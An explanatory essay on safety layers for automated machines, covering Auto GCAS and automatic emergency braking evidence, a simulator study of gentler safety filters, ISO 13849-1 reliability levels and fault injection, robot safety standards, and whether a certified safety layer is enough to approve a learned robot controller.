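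One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 crashes. If a more cautious version prevented all of them when switched on, but led one pilot in fifty to leave it off, it would save no more lives. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which should reopen whenever something might be in the way, because a false alarm barely inconveniences the passengers.

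The order does not suit every machine. When Auto GCAS detects a fault in itself, it stops intervening, which is reasonable because a trained pilot is still flying. If the delivery robot's safety layer did the same, only the unchecked controller would be driving the robot, so the robot has to stop instead.

### How many aircraft has it saved?

The most recent Air Force count that The Aviationist cites, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin also gives 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The F-22 carries one person, so the highest figures add up to 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

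The number of F-22 saves depends on how a save is defined. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted all three cases as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In the 2016 case, the software only sounded an alert at 1,540 feet, and the disoriented pilot recovered by himself. The Safety Center counted it because he probably would not have noticed in time without the alert. The F-22 version also uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, instead of a terrain profile, so there is less data for reconstructing what would have happened otherwise.

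Every count of prevented crashes involves some judgment, because nobody can observe a crash that didn't happen. The counts also leave out flight hours, false activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Still, it would be hard to dismiss most of the 15 cases, and several involved an unconscious or badly disoriented pilot.

The US Navy has tested ATAWS, a system related to Auto GCAS, for older F/A-18 Hornets. It takes over only after the pilot has missed both visible and audible warnings. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 test flights, 16 of them devoted to false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. Sixteen flights without a false activation would show only that the rate is below about 17 per cent per flight. The testers relied more on the match between the aircraft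 and the simulator, which they checked at 177 test points. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that Canada and Australia are also adding such systems. According to a later Aviation Week report, the Navy's newer Super Hornets and Growlers will get Auto GCAS itself.

Civil aviation has even less evidence from service. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that lands a light aircraft by itself, is on more than 2,500 aircraft, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation outside testing, which was successful. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of 5 per cent, so the case for trusting Autoland has to come from tests and analysis done beforehand.

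### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide the large samples that aviation lacks. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared cars that had the system with the same models without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often, while those with only the warning did so 27 per cent less often. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, found in 2025 that the reduction in these crashes was 46 per cent for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023.

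The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and depends on conditions. Cicchino's 2022 study found 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no detectable benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. An average can therefore hide conditions in which a safety layer has little or no effect, and many pedestrian deaths happen on dark roads.

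False activations are harder to count, because a car that brakes for nothing usually leaves no crash report. In February 2022 the US regulator opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. That is about one complaint per 6,000 cars, but most drivers who experience a false stop probably never report it. The regulator's April 2024 emergency-braking rule tests for false activation by having the car drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars.

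Some crash statistics can even make false braking look like a benefit. Researchers often don't know how far each car was driven, so they use the crashes in which a car was struck from behind as a measure of its exposure to traffic. The estimated effect is

1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) / (striking ÷ struck, without it).

Suppose cars without the system strike 100 vehicles and are struck 100 times, and the same number of cars with it strike 50 and are struck 100 times. The ratio of striking to struck falls by half, so the estimated reduction is 50 per cent. If false braking causes ten more cars with the system to be struck from behind, their ratio becomes 50/110 and the estimated reduction rises to 55 per cent, even though there are ten more crashes.

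People who buy equipped cars may also drive differently, and comparing identical models only partly removes that difference. Still, several studies using different methods found a reduction of about half, which is too large for such biases to explain. This is much better evidence than a count of saves, but it can't show how the same braking system would perform if something other than a human were driving.

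### When a gentler filter works better

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment and then takes over completely. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer this to a filter that acts earlier and more gently. The study used 83 people in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and compared driving without help, with a last-moment filter and with the paper's own "human-centred" filter.

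Both filters use a safety value V, which the researchers trained a neural network to estimate from simulated driving, because nobody had equations for the simulator's cars. The last-moment filter overrides the driver entirely once V reaches zero. The human-centred filter uses a control barrier function h that updates in steps, so its condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now).

With α = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 can fall no lower than 0.9 in one step. If a novice driver misses the braking point at a hairpin bend, the filter adds some braking and steering.

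The human-centred filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no help, without making drivers feel less in control. It also scored better than the last-moment filter on control, comfort and satisfaction, and was at least as robust.

Racing and flying differ in how often the filter has to act, which would explain why this result appears to contradict the experience with Auto GCAS. A racing driver is near the limit at every corner, so a filter that took over abruptly would do so constantly. A fighter pilot may never trigger Auto GCAS in a whole career, and a version that intervened earlier and more gently would mostly interfere with ordinary low flying. The delivery robot is closer to the racing car, since it meets people in every aisle. However, the study took place in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, and a neural estimate of V lacks the guarantee of an exact one.

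### From hazard to required reliability

A new machine has no service record when it is up for approval, so approval depends mostly on analysis and testing. An engineer starts with a hazard analysis, such as STPA, and derives safety functions from it. For the delivery robot, one function might be "stop when a person enters the protective field".

ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, then sets how reliable the function must be. The engineer answers three questions: whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The answers lead to one of five performance levels:

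| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures of the safety function |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A robot needs level d if it could seriously injure people who are often nearby but could usually step aside. A hundred such robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so if their safety functions only just met level d, the fleet would have almost one dangerous failure a year. A failure can lead to an accident only if somebody is in the way while the safety function is out of action.

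### Coverage, and breaking things on purpose

Reaching level d usually takes two channels and some feedback on both. For example, two relays in series can each cut the robot's motor current. If one welds shut, the other still stops the robot, so without feedback nobody notices that the protection now depends on a single relay. If each relay fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that the second fails within a year of the first is about 8 per cent. A daily test would find the first failure within a day, and the chance that the second relay fails in that time is about 1 in 4,000.

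Engineers measure this feedback by its diagnostic coverage:

DC = rate of dangerous failures the tests detect / rate of all dangerous failures.

If a component has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, diagnostics that detect 90 per cent of these failures leave one undetected per million hours, and diagnostics that detect 99 per cent leave one per ten million. ISO 13849-1 assigns 99 per cent coverage to a relay with an extra contact mechanically linked to the main ones, because the controller can read whether the main contacts opened, not just whether they were commanded to. Less direct monitoring is assigned between 90 and 99 per cent, depending on the application. A two-channel design must also score at least 65 out of 100 on the standard's checklist for common-cause failures.

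Fault-injection tests these claims by deliberately causing faults. For the delivery robot, testers might unplug the scanner, freeze its data, cut a cable or hold one relay closed, then check whether the robot stops within the stated time. Detecting all of 100 injected faults supports diagnostic coverage of about 97 per cent, while supporting 99 per cent takes about 300 faults with no misses. In both cases, the injected faults have to resemble those that occur in service.

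The reliability figures cover failures caused by broken parts. If a scanner has no fault but doesn't detect a glass door, that doesn't count as a dangerous failure, so separate tests are needed to show what the scanner can detect.

### What the standards require

The standards for robots were written mostly for machines that become safe when they lose power:

| Document | Standing | Feedback | Stops |
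|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025, industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025, replacing the 2011 edition | Safety functions must reach stated performance levels; a robot that waits under power near people needs monitoring that detects any movement | An emergency stop, plus a protective stop that devices such as scanners can trigger |
| ISO 13849-1:2023, safety-related controls | Fourth edition | Diagnostic coverage, in proportion to the required level | A safety stop overrides normal operation, and resetting it must not restart the machine |
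| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively | Draft | Not yet settled | Must deal with robots that fall when the power goes off |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, AI and functional safety | Technical report, guidance only | Suggests monitoring AI components with conventional ones | No binding requirement |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | A remote supervisor must receive information from autonomous mobile machines | The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or send it to a safe position |

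The delivery robot's wheeled base falls under a different standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, which requires performance level d for the function that detects people. The draft standard for balancing robots matters because a conventional emergency stop must end with the power off, and a humanoid can fall when it loses power.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components by how well existing methods can assure their safety. Existing safety standards can handle Class I components. Class II components need additional methods, and engineers can identify ones that would be sufficient. Class III is for components where no sufficient methods can be identified. The report also distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside the function that can still affect it. A VLA with a separate safety layer is the second kind, since the layer has to intervene more often when the model is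 erratic. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would contain actual requirements.

The EU regulation is stricter about learning in the safety layer than in the task controller. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must assess it, and the machine must keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year.

### Is an approved safety layer enough?

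Some engineers argue that if the safety layer keeps the machine safe whatever the task controller does, the controller needs no safety evidence. Hobbs and colleagues come close to this view when they call run-time assurance "a *near-term certification path*" for autonomous controllers. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes how to bound a complex function with run-time assurance. Verifying the controller itself looks hopeless if it is a large neural network, because nobody knows how to verify one to the level required in aviation.

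EASA, the European aviation regulator, is more demanding in its guidance on machine learning. It asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model handles new situations. Monitoring can make up for some gaps in that evidence but does not replace it. Hobbs and colleagues also expect some confidence in the controller, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

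The service records support the second view more than people usually notice. Auto GCAS and emergency braking both supervise licensed humans, who have shown in training and tests that they seldom need rescuing. Their records are therefore weak evidence of how a safety layer would perform if it had to intervene often. Suppose a pilot enters a fatal dive once in 100,000 flight hours and the system prevents 98 per cent of the crashes. One aircraft is then lost every 5 million hours. If a learned controller entered such a dive every 100 hours, an aircraft would be lost every 5,000 hours, even with the same system.

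A single cause, such as low sun shining into a shared camera, can also make the safety layer and the controller fail together, so a claim that they fail independently needs evidence about when the controller goes wrong. A safety layer covers only the harms somebody specified. A motion filter, for example, doesn't cover mixing bleach with acid.

Developers can nevertheless rely on far weaker evidence for the controller than for the safety layer. If the layer fails once in 10,000 demands, a controller that needs it to intervene once in 100 hours meets a target of one accident in a million hours. Developers can show with 95 per cent confidence that demands are no more frequent than this by running the robot for about 300 hours without one, or a fleet of 100 robots for three hours. Showing the layer's failure rate with the same confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a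 test rig can supply. Testing the whole robot against the accident target would take about three million hours. Testing the two separately works only if the layer's failures are independent of the controller's, and developers must repeat the 300 hours each time they retrain the model.

An approved safety layer can be enough by itself if it covers every serious harm, its fallback is harmless, and it still works under constant demand. An interlocked guard on a press nearly meets these conditions. A robot that shares an aisle with people and handles their chemicals does not, so its approval should rest on both the layer's certificate and a measured upper limit on how often the layer has to intervene.
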